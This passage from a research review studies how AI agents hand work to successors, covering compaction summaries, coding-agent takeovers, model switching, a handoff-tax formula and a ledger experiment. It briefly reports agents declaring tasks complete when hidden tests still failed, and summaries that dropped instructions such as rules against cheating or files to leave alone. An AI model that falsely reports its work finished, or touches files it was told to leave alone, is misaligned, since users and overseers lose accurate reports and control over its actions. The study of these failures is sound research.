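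*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. An agent that keeps the original text can look up a missing detail later. A model can also lose much of its information in a single rewrite. In one case reported in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a model had to rewrite all its notes at every step. Once the notes had grown long, the model replaced them with a much shorter version, and its performance dropped sharply.

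Realistic tasks do not always show such a drop. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing models with million-token context windows to summarise after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens barely changed their scores on long tasks. Saving the full earlier context to a file did not reliably help either. This seems to conflict with Liu's advice, but a file helps only if the agent opens it and knows what to look for, while the writers in compaction relay had the whole record in front of them. Coding agents also usually have a description of what to build, and their finished code stays on disk, so they depend on the summary much less than agents in a world with hidden rules do.

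The summaries did lose instructions. On one benchmark, the first summary left out about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and later summaries left out more. In real users' sessions, requests about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared far more often than descriptions of what to build. If a summary omits an instruction not to touch a certain file, the agent can change that file and still produce a working program, so a test that scores only the program would miss the mistake.

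## Coding agents that take over unfinished work

A coding agent that takes over from another inherits the files the first agent changed, and can read, run and test them. Experiments on such takeovers can therefore measure how much an explanation adds when the second agent already has the work.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue has hidden tests that check whether an agent's changes resolve it. They call the effort a new agent spends rediscovering what the first one knew "handoff debt", and it makes up a large part of the new agent's work in getting oriented.

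### Stopping an agent partway

KC and Budathoki used 75 tasks that the benchmark rates at between 15 minutes and four hours of work. The first agent always ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. They stopped it at up to three points in each task:

- after its first change to the source code (75 cases);
- after the first test result, or similar check, that followed a change (75 cases);
- after the first change it made following a failed test (31 cases).

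At each of these 181 handoff points, they froze the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. A successor then received the repository and the original issue, in one of four versions:

- The repository alone came with no account of the earlier work.
- The raw trace added the log of the first agent's commands, edits and results.
- Summary notes added a free-form account by the first agent's model.
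- Structured notes added a fixed form. Software filled in facts such as the changed files and the last test run, and the model filled in what it had done, what was uncertain and what to do next.

The successors ran on Qwen again or on one of two other open models of similar size, Gemma and Devstral, for a total of 2,172 runs. Every successor received a warning that the existing work might be finished, partial or wrong, and instructions to check any notes against the code.

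### Less effort, but not always more success

In the results below, an event is one action by the agent or one response from its tools. Prompt tokens are all the tokens the model reads over the whole run, including text it rereads at later steps.

| Successor | Information | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository alone | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
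| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Repository alone | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Repository alone | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
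| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Any account of the earlier work reduced median events by 20 to 59 per cent and prompt tokens by 42 to 63 per cent. The reductions look somewhat smaller when each run is paired with the repository-only run from the same handoff point. The 95 per cent interval is 42 to 50 per cent fewer events for Qwen with the trace, but only 1 to 18 per cent fewer for Gemma with structured notes. None of the nine intervals includes zero. KC and Budathoki found similar reductions when they repeated some handoffs three times and when they used Gemma or Devstral as the first agent.

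The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the raw trace, about 10,000 with either kind of notes, and 7,200 with the repository alone. The trace still halved the total reading, because the successor needed far fewer steps. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes, which are probably few by comparison. Reading 80,000 characters of trace once takes perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, while the notes saved a Qwen successor about a million.

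The effect on success is less certain. The trace raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes clearly helped Devstral, by about ten points, but the gains of one to five points for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. The reported significance tests overstate the certainty of even the trace's gains for Qwen and Gemma, because the tests treat 181 handoffs from 75 tasks as independent.

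Notes saved effort without reliably raising success partly because the successors had plenty of budget. Each could take up to 500 steps over four hours, so most had room to rediscover what the first agent knew. With a limit of 60 events, more than half of the Qwen successors given only the repository would have run out of budget, compared with fewer than half of those given notes. Saving effort should therefore raise success more when each worker's budget is shorter.

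The repository alone may save a successor very little work. Qwen's runs as the first agent had a median length of 107 events, while a Qwen successor with only the files took 99. If the first-agent runs were complete, the successor did almost as much work as an agent starting from nothing.

Bad notes can also waste effort without changing the success rate. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined outdated lines in the instruction files that many projects keep for coding agents. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time, which made them do extra work, but they usually still finished the task. They never followed an outdated description of where some code was, perhaps because they could easily see the error.

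### Handoffs after a failed test

Successors given only the repository had the most work to do when the first agent had changed its code after a failed test. Qwen's median was 122 events for these handoffs, compared with 101 for handoffs after a first edit and 93 for those after a first test result. Gemma and Devstral showed the same pattern.

When an agent changes code in response to a failed test, the repository contains the new code but usually not the reasons for it, such as which test failed and how. A successor may rerun the same test, or spend time working out whether an odd-looking line is a mistake or a deliberate fix, much like the relay players who inherited the faulty line in *Step Numbers*.

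With the trace, which contains this evidence, Qwen's successes at these points rose from 11 to 15 out of 31 and Devstral's from 6 to 12. Gemma had two more successes with the trace but two fewer with summary notes. With only 31 cases, these differences are imprecise. The first agent had failed a test on every task, so the tasks may also be harder than average, and some of the extra effort may be unrelated to the handoff.

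### Unsolved tasks and finished ones

At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the first agent had already resolved the issue, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At 110 others, the issue was still unresolved, and at the remaining 10, the first agent had broken something that used to work.

The unsolved tasks are the best test of whether one worker can finish what another began, and successors solved few of them. They solved 14 to 24 per cent with the repository alone, and 24 to 28 per cent with whichever form of information worked best for each model.

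Much of Devstral's gain from notes came from tasks that were already finished when it took over. It broke 14 of the 61 finished solutions when it had only the repository, but just one when it also had summary notes. Those 13 tasks make up most of the 17 that Devstral gained from summaries. It solved only three more of the 110 unsolved tasks. With structured notes, it solved eight more unsolved tasks than with the repository alone and left ten more finished solutions intact.

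The two kinds of notes performed about equally well, with solve rates within 1.2 points of each other for every successor. Results did differ on individual issues, however. On one, the structured notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about a partial fix, and only the successor with those notes succeeded. On another, they left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed while those with the trace or the summary succeeded. Each version was run only once in each case, so these differences may be due to chance.

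The structured form also had a field for whether the task still had to be completed. The wording in KC and Budathoki's example matches their own labels, which depend on the hidden tests, so the form may have contained information that a real first agent would lack. If so, that information made little difference on finished tasks, where summaries did about as well as the form.

### Switching between a cheaper and a stronger model

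Programmers can also switch models during a task, to a stronger one when the agent struggles or to a cheaper one when the hard part seems to be over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of switch on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol.

The second model took over at one of seven points, ranging from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model normally takes on tasks of similar difficulty. The first model's edits always stayed in the repository. In addition, the second model received either the full transcript, a summary written by either model, or nothing else ("edits only"). The experiment took 58,000 runs, including single-model runs for comparison.

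The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task, including the first model's part. It covers only tasks that the first model had not finished before the switch, so the figures for a model working alone differ between columns.

| Condition | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
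| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full transcript | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by second model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Edits only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
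| Restart with stronger model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | – | – |

In the last row, the user pays for the cheaper model's partial work, discards its transcript and edits, and starts the stronger model afresh. For Haiku and Opus, this was cheaper than passing on the full transcript and solved ten percentage points more of the tasks. Ganz and colleagues use the term "handoff tax" for the penalty in cost and quality of continuing another model's work, not for the general overhead of dividing up a task.

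Much of this penalty for Opus came from longer prompts. Each of its steps cost 2.2 times as much with Haiku's full transcript as with Haiku's summary. The transcript also seems to have misled the stronger models. Removing it while keeping the edits raised the success rate by 3.1 points for Opus and 12.2 for Sol. Both still did worse than after a restart, so the inherited edits probably did harm too. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only about a point.

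The transcript was more useful when Haiku took over from Opus and when Luna took over from Sol. Haiku's solve rate was 4.7 points higher with the transcript than with the edits alone, and Luna's was 5.6 points higher. Without any account of the earlier work, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with the first model's summary, and Luna took twice as many.

This helps explain why the trace helped every successor in KC and Budathoki's experiment. None of those models was much stronger than the first agent, and Devstral, which did worst with the repository alone, gained the most. *Scrouting* (2026) found a similar pattern when one agent explored the code and passed its findings to another that fixed the bug. The three weaker fixing models gained two to five points, and the strongest lost four. None of these changes was statistically significant. Chance also tends to produce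 this pattern, because a model that got lucky when working alone will usually score lower the second time.

Fixed switch points may also make moving to a stronger model look less useful than it is, since a user would normally wait for signs of trouble before switching. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a program to decide when to switch based on the agent's progress. This method solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 for a fixed switch point at similar cost.

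The benchmark is another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. About 59 per cent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. All the frontier models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some fixes or task details from memory. A model that remembers a fix needs notes less and has more to gain from a restart, so both experiments may understate how useful good notes are on new problems.

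### Work that only looks finished

Work that is almost right may be the most damaging kind for an agent to take over. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although the hidden tests still failed. They then gave five newer models the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them, but not its transcript or any sign that it had failed.

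On 90 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, all five models did much worse when they took over unfinished work than when they started from the original code. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 72.2 to 20.0 per cent, and GPT-6 Sol's from 65.6 to 33.5. The drops ranged from 20.6 to 53.5 points, even though the typical inherited repository already passed 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests.

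The agents always looked at the inherited changes, but tended to treat them as a guide to what was left to do instead of going back to the request. None discarded the changes and started again, although all were free to. In 59 to 88 per cent of failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. In one such run, Gemini inspected the changes and ran the project's own tests. They all passed, and it submitted without editing a file. Gemini had passed all 11 of the tests that the inherited version failed when it started from the original code.

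An average handoff should do less damage than this, because Li and colleagues selected failed work. They also gave no warning like the one in KC and Budathoki's instructions, and did not test whether one would help. A note from the first agent might have made things worse, because that agent had treated the work as finished.

### When the files do not hold the work

Notes may add little to success in the coding experiments because most of the earlier work is already in the code. If so, notes should matter more when less of that work is in the files, as in Liu's worlds with hidden rules.

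*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) provides another test, using 739 artificial tasks in which the successor has no working repository. The successor might have to report what a user has already decided, or complete an order without repeating an earlier address change. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8 per cent of tasks when given a prose summary, 44.7 per cent with the most recent part of the transcript, 52.1 per cent with structured notes and 57.9 per cent with the full history. The first three were matched in length, so the differences among them reflect the choice of what to pass on.

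These results favour structured notes more strongly than the coding experiment does, but they are not conclusive. The length limit cut off some summaries, and on some tasks the model writing the structured notes had information about which fields the successor would have to report. On 429 tasks without either problem, structured notes still scored three points higher than summaries on average. Their advantage over the recent transcript also depended on the scoring. When the researchers added a check on the reported order status, five of the six models completed fewer tasks with structured notes than with the transcript.

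The direction of the handoff also matters outside coding. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models during sequences of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. When a small Qwen model took over from a larger one, it completed 28.6 per cent of the remaining tasks with the full history and 14.7 per cent with summaries. When the larger model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7 per cent with the full history and 29.9 per cent with summaries. The models tended to copy the working habits in the history they inherited, and the small model wrote more detailed product searches after reading the larger one's. A transcript can therefore help a weaker successor by showing it how to work, which a list of results or the finished files would not do.

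On desktop computer tasks, where earlier changes stay on the machine, the results look more like those from coding. In *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), hiding an agent's progress notes increased its calls to the model by 23.8 per cent without reducing the number of tasks it fully completed. Its average partial score did fall, from 55.9 to 44.6 per cent, though the test included only 40 tasks. A complete log can also replace notes. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that repeatedly deleting a game-playing agent's notes lowered its score by about four points when it had no log, but barely lowered it when the agent could search a full record of the game.

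Web research fits the pattern less well. Ganz and colleagues also switched from Luna to Sol on 200 difficult questions that required web searches. With Luna's full transcript, Sol came close to its usual success rate, but it still took 30.4 steps on average, compared with 33.4 when starting afresh. Luna had spent 23 steps on the search, but its findings saved Sol only three.

These experiments differ in their tasks and models as well as in how much the files hold, so the comparison is indirect. A more direct test would repeat KC and Budathoki's handoffs with the first agent's edits removed, giving its notes to some successors and nothing to others. If successors can solve tasks without notes because they have the edited files, notes should raise the solve rate more in this test than they did with the edits in place.

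## One growing context or a chain of fresh agents

In Liu's worlds with hidden rules, an agent that kept its full history learned more than a chain of agents that passed on notes. But language models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills. A chain of fresh agents keeps each context short, though it may lose information at every handoff. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, derived a formula for when the chain should start to outperform the single agent, and tested the idea on a bookkeeping task.

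### Adding up the errors

In a task of L steps, every step has to succeed. Anchan and Sen define the log-loss of a step that fails with probability ε as g = −log(1 − ε), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The chances of success multiply from step to step, so the log-losses add. When failures are rare, g is almost equal to ε, so a 1 per cent chance of failure is a log-loss of about 0.01 nats. A total log-loss of 0.69 nats means a 50 per cent chance of finishing the task without an error.

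A single agent starts with c₀ tokens of instructions and adds k tokens to its context with every step, so its context holds c₀ + kt tokens at step t. A fresh agent in a chain starts with the same instructions and a note of s tokens from its predecessor, so its context holds c₀ + s + ki tokens at its own i-th step, regardless of how many steps earlier agents took.

The context degradation curve gives the log-loss g of a step when the context contains c tokens. In the simplest case, it is a straight line, g = g₀ + λc, where the slope λ is the log-loss each token adds.

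Replacing a long history with a note has two effects. The note may leave out something useful, which raises the error rate, and it shortens the context, which lowers it. The handoff tax, h, is the size of the first effect alone, in nats per handoff. To measure it, researchers can have an agent do the next few steps twice, once with its full history and once from a note. They then use the curve to work out how much the shorter context should have helped, and add that amount to the difference. (The handoff tax that Ganz and colleagues measured is a different quantity.)

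### When the chain starts to win

Suppose first that every agent in the chain does just one step. At step t, the single agent has k(t − 1) − s more tokens in its context than a fresh agent would, so its log-loss is higher by λ(k(t − 1) − s). The chain pays h for each of its L − 1 handoffs. Adding up steps 2 to L gives the chain's total advantage:

D(L) = (L − 1) × (λkL/2 − λs − h).

This is positive when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk), so the chain first wins at a depth of

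L* = floor(2(h + λs)/(λk)) + 1,

where "floor" means rounding down. (The smallest possible value is 2, because a one-step task has no handoff.) The single agent's extra errors grow with the square of the number of steps, while the cost of the handoffs grows only in proportion to it. If the curve keeps rising, the chain must therefore win eventually.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with made-up but plausible values: λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, with 1,000 tokens of instructions and g₀ = 0.002. Each step makes every later step of the single agent worse by λk = 0.002 nats. Each handoff makes the chain worse by 0.02 nats, plus 0.0015 for reading the note. The formula gives 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so the chain is more likely to succeed from depth 22. At that depth, both have about a 52 per cent chance of success. At depth 100, the single agent's chance is 0.002 per cent and the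 chain's is 4.8 per cent.

### How many steps each agent should do

Even 4.8 per cent is poor, because a chain that hands off after every step pays the handoff tax 99 times. If each agent does m steps, the tax works out at h/m per step. But each agent's own context now grows for longer, which adds about λkm/2 per step. The sum of these two costs is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m* = √(2h/(λk)).

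In the example, this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 steps. With five steps per agent, the chain's chance of success at depth 100 rises from 4.8 to 16 per cent, and the chain starts to outperform the single growing context at depth 8 instead of 22. The formula for L* applies only to handoffs after every step, so it can understate the usefulness of a chain with a well-chosen number of steps per agent.

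This formula gives a best length, unlike the relay formula b/(b − r), in which longer turns always help. The square root makes the best length fairly insensitive to measurement errors, since quadrupling the handoff tax only doubles that length. The formula assumes that h is the same for any m, so the best length could be different if an agent with more steps to do needs a fuller note.

If accuracy does not fall as context grows, λ is zero and the chain never beats a single growing context, because each handoff either hurts or makes no difference. Tran and Kiela's theorem covers this case.

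If accuracy falls for a while and then levels off, a fresh context might gain less accuracy on any single step than a handoff loses, so one-step agents would never outperform a single growing context. Agents that do several steps still could, because each goes through one handoff and benefits from the shorter context on several steps. In one such calculation by Anchan and Sen, one-step agents never outperform the single context, two-step agents first do so at depth 26, and five-step agents at depth 9. If accuracy instead holds steady up to a certain context length and then declines, an agent should normally keep working until it nears that length.

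The assumption that one failed step ruins the task suits a calculation in which nobody checks the intermediate results, but it suits programming less well because an agent can run a test, find its mistake and fix it. Anchan and Sen extend the formulas to include a checker at each handoff. They suggest that a checker with a fresh context would catch more errors than an agent reviewing its own work, but have not tested this.

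### A ledger of up to 100 transactions

In their main experiment, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, track the balance of an account that starts at 50,000. The transactions are deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, temporary holds, releases of those holds, and reversals of earlier deposits or withdrawals. A release or reversal gives only the ID of a transaction from 3 to 12 steps earlier, so the agent has to look up the amount in its context or its note. Memo lines without digits bring each transaction to about 400 tokens.

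The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, all open holds, and the IDs and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Transactions refer only to these items, so a correct note contains everything the next agent needs. This makes handoffs much easier in the ledger than in Liu's worlds.

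Anchan and Sen count a step as correct if the balance changes by the right amount, even if the balance itself was already wrong. Fees are an exception, because a percentage of a wrong balance is also wrong, so they leave fees out of their predictions. The single agent's failure rate rose steeply with the length of its context:

| Tokens in context | Failed steps | Failed steps, without fees |
|---|---|---|
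| Under 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| 13,000–16,000 | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 29.4% | 22.7% |
| 30,000–36,000 | 59.8% | 54.8% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 70.7% | 68.2% |

A limit of 512 tokens per step, which includes the model's reasoning, explains only a small part of this rise. The single agent reasoned for longer as its context grew, from about 20 tokens per step to about 150, and 5.1 per cent of its steps hit the limit, compared with 0.13 per cent of the chain's. Excluding the steps that hit the limit lowers the non-fee failure rate in the longest contexts from 68 per cent to 60.

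### What a handoff cost

To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen used another 100 ledgers. An agent worked through twelve transactions, then either did the next five in the same conversation or left them to a fresh agent with a note. Anchan and Sen tried three limits on the note's length, which produced notes averaging 137, 183 and 255 tokens. The failure rates below exclude fees.

| Starting point | Failed steps | Handoff tax (nats) |
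|---|---|---|
| Full history | 5.2% | – |
| 137-token note | 3.2% | 0.077 |
| 183-token note | 2.0% | 0.036 |
| 255-token note | 1.8% | 0.015 |

The agents made fewer mistakes with any of the notes than with the full history. The tax is still positive because, according to the curve, the shorter context should have reduced mistakes even further. The tax also includes the risk of miscopying the balance, which happened in one of the 300 notes. That error accounts for more than a quarter of the tax for the 183-token note.

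A tax of 0.036 nats lowers the chance of success by about 3.5 per cent per handoff. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true tax could be zero or five times as high. If the estimates are right, the longest note was worth its length, because going from 183 to 255 tokens lowered the tax by 0.021 nats, while the additional text would add only about 0.003 nats over five steps.

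### Predictions and results

Anchan and Sen used the curve and the tax for the 183-token note to calculate that a chain of five-step agents should overtake the single agent at depth 10. They ran both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. The predictions are for getting every non-fee transaction right and, in the chain, also copying the balance correctly in every note.

| | 20 transactions | 50 transactions | 100 transactions |
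|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, predicted | 46% | 1% | 0% |
| Single agent, observed | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| Chain, predicted | 61% | 27% | 7% |
| Chain, observed | 69% | 24% | 11% |
| Single agent, exact final balance | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| Chain, exact final balance | 64% | 18% | 10% |

The chain outperformed the single agent at every depth, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. The difference in final balances at depth 20 is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but the evidence at greater depths is strong. The single agent did slightly better than predicted on the shorter ledgers, probably because its failures were concentrated on the harder ledgers. The formula assumes that failures are independent, so it underestimates the chance of a perfect run.

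The experiment does not test the predicted crossover, since all three depths are well beyond 10. The prediction is also imprecise. When Anchan and Sen recalculated it on resampled data, it ranged from 6 to 27, a range that includes the shallowest depth they ran.

The results also constrain the handoff tax only weakly. If the tax were zero, the chain's predicted success would be roughly 68, 37 and 14 per cent at the three depths. The prediction would be closer to the result at depth 20 but clearly too high at depth 50. Most of the chain's advantage comes from the steep rise in the single agent's errors, so a chain with almost any small tax would have outperformed the single agent.

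The predictions use no results from the chain, but Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete, having first tried a different one. They could have favored, even unintentionally, choices that made the fit look good. A new experiment at depths above and below 10, with the method fixed in advance, would be much more convincing.

The budgets were not quite equal here either. Both systems had the same limit per step, but the chain's notes were additional to it. At depth 20, the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent (1,611 against 806), although at depth 100 the totals were almost equal. The chain read less, because the single agent reread its growing history at each step. At depth 100, the single agent read about 2 million tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the chain.

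Running out of tokens does not explain why the single agent did worse at depth 20. On 98 of those 100 ledgers, neither system hit its token limit, and the result was much the same, with the single agent at 49 per cent and the chain at 65. But writing the notes may itself have helped. Every five steps, the chain wrote a compact list of the balance, the holds and the recent amounts, while the single agent had to search for these among the memo lines. Anchan and Sen did not test a single agent that wrote the same list into its own conversation, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the list and how much from the fresh context.

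### A forgotten instruction

In an earlier pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen measured the effect of irrelevant text. They gave the model 100 arithmetic word problems with six operations each, and ran each problem twice at each of five context lengths. Each prompt began with an instruction to end with the answer in a certain format, followed by up to 63,000 tokens of ordinary prose without digits, and then the problem.

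| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Required answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

As the context grew, the model's arithmetic did not get measurably worse, but its responses failed to follow the format more often. At the longest context, 51 responses lacked the answer line, and 47 of those still gave the correct number. The missing line would matter little to a person reading the responses, but a program that looks for it would count all 51 as failures.

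Whether a chain is worthwhile therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If only arithmetic errors count, the failure rate stays flat as the context grows, so handoffs don't help. If a missing answer line also counts, failures stay near 10 per cent up to 32,000 tokens and then rise to about 30 per cent. In that case, with a handoff tax of h = 0.02 and 400 tokens per step, one-step agents would start to outperform a single growing context at depth 103. With 2,000 tokens per step, which is more typical of agents that read a lot of tool output, they would do so at depth 20. These depths are rough, because the handoff tax is an assumption and the point where failures start to rise is uncertain.

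Repeating the instruction next to the question might solve the problem with much less work. Anchan and Sen expect this to flatten the curve but did not try it. A handoff doesn't reliably prevent forgotten instructions, since automatic summaries of coding sessions also tend to omit them.

### Length, steps or past mistakes

The same model's arithmetic remained accurate through 63,000 tokens of prose in the pilot but broke down within 45,000 tokens on the ledger. The two experiments ran on different software, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The tasks also differed in an important way, since each word problem was self-contained, while every ledger step depended on the previous step's balance and sometimes on an older amount. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that when a model had to keep a running count, added text damaged the count far more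 than the work within each step.

On the ledger, the amount of text, the number of steps and the number of the agent's own mistakes in its context all increase together. The mistakes may matter a good deal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models become more likely to make new errors when they see their own earlier ones. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, but hiding older turns works only for tasks in which no step depends on them. The effect of earlier errors also seems to go away when models reason before each answer, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which summarises the same research.

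The number of steps alone cannot explain the ledger results, because the fresh agents failed on only about 3.3 per cent of non-fee steps over the same ledgers, including those with 100 transactions. But a fresh agent has both a shorter context and no record of past mistakes, so the experiment does not separate their effects. If past mistakes cause most of the later errors, deleting or correcting them might work as well as starting a fresh agent.

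Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that performance depends on the number of steps and that shortening the context hurts it. Mittal tested nine mostly older models on several tasks, including a ledger. The models received the same operations one at a time with the full conversation, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full conversation, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single message.

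Shortening the history also removed information, including some of the model's earlier reasoning, which in Anchan and Sen's terms is like a high handoff tax at every step. The faster decline therefore shows that cutting an agent's history can easily do more harm than good, but not that a long context is harmless. The notes on the ledger worked because someone had decided in advance exactly what they should contain.

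Accuracy may also decline as a model works through its own reasoning, even without new material. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that the error rate rises linearly with the number of reasoning steps, and reports a measured slope of about 0.001 per step, half the slope in Anchan and Sen's illustration. Using this slope in their formula, with everything else unchanged, moves the crossover for one-step agents from depth 22 to depth 42.

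### Context degradation in larger models

Larger and newer models also do worse with longer contexts, but their general long-context scores fall far less than with the ledger, where the failure rate rose from 3 to 71 per cent within 45,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, and one model lost nothing.

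The declines are much larger when agents have to find and combine information themselves. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, gave agents 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of material to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. These were the success rates:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
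|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Part of this decline comes from the extra work rather than context degradation, because more courses also mean more exams to get right. If Opus 4.5 had a constant 4 per cent risk of a mistake for every 8,000 tokens of material, it would succeed 85 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens, 72 per cent at 64,000 and 52 per cent at 128,000. The extra work could explain the whole decline up to 32,000 tokens, but not the steeper one after that. The test at 256,000 tokens was harder still because the material no longer fitted into Opus's 200,000-token window. GPT-5.2 started lower and declined far more slowly than the same calculation would predict, so the calculation separates the two effects only roughly.

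The agents' behaviour gives better evidence that long contexts did harm. Beyond about 96,000 tokens of material, most agents stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. Zeng and colleagues also saw them forget earlier instructions and slightly alter facts they had read correctly. Better ways of managing the context, such as clearing old tool results or letting the agent process data with code, raised success rates substantially.

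These models are about a year old, and newer ones do better. The website Agentpedia lists Anthropic's results on GraphWalks, which tests how well a model traces connections through a large network written out as text. When the text grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1, and the stronger Claude Mythos 5's fell from 91.1 to 79.4. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely mastered RULER, long a standard test of this kind, but not the newer OOLONG.

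Anthropic also says Claude Fable 5 can stay "focused across millions of tokens". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the model passed 87.6 per cent of the hidden tests when it rebuilt existing programs in runs of up to a million tokens. This score is averaged over runs of all lengths, so it does not show whether the agent made more mistakes late in a run. Agents that rebuild a program can also test it and repair earlier errors, unlike the agents with the ledger.

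None of these results gives the slope λ for a current frontier model on a long task, so nobody can yet use the formulas to choose a turn length for one. For gpt-oss-20b, the measured slope and handoff tax give a best length of about 4.8 steps, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. Because the formula takes a square root, a model whose curve was ten times flatter, with the same handoff tax, should do about 15 steps before handing over, only about three times as many.

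## Long texts divided among parallel readers

The agents in the ledger experiment worked one after another. Agents can also work in parallel when a long text already exists. A program cuts the text into pieces, each agent reads one piece and writes a short message, and a final agent, the manager, answers using only the messages. No agent sees two distant passages side by side, so the manager must work out anything that depends on both from the messages.

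### From a chain of readers to a tree

An early method, *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), was still partly a relay. Each agent received a piece of the text and the previous agent's message, within a limit of 8,000 tokens, then updated the message and passed it on. A manager answered from the final message. On questions about whole books and film scripts, the chain scored 25.3 with one of Google's PaLM 2 models, compared with 17.0 for parallel readers who all wrote to a manager and 11.3 for parallel readers who each answered and then voted. The chain also beat both parallel methods on the other seven datasets. The researchers argue that when a question has two steps, a parallel reader who holds the second fact may not recognise that it matters without knowing the first.

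With Claude 3 Opus, the chain scored 24.0 on the same questions, compared with 6.6 when Opus read up to 200,000 tokens at once. Context length cannot be the main reason for that low score, because Opus scored only 5.9 when given 8,000 tokens of selected passages. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises long answers even when they are correct, so the chain may have scored higher simply because its manager wrote shorter ones.

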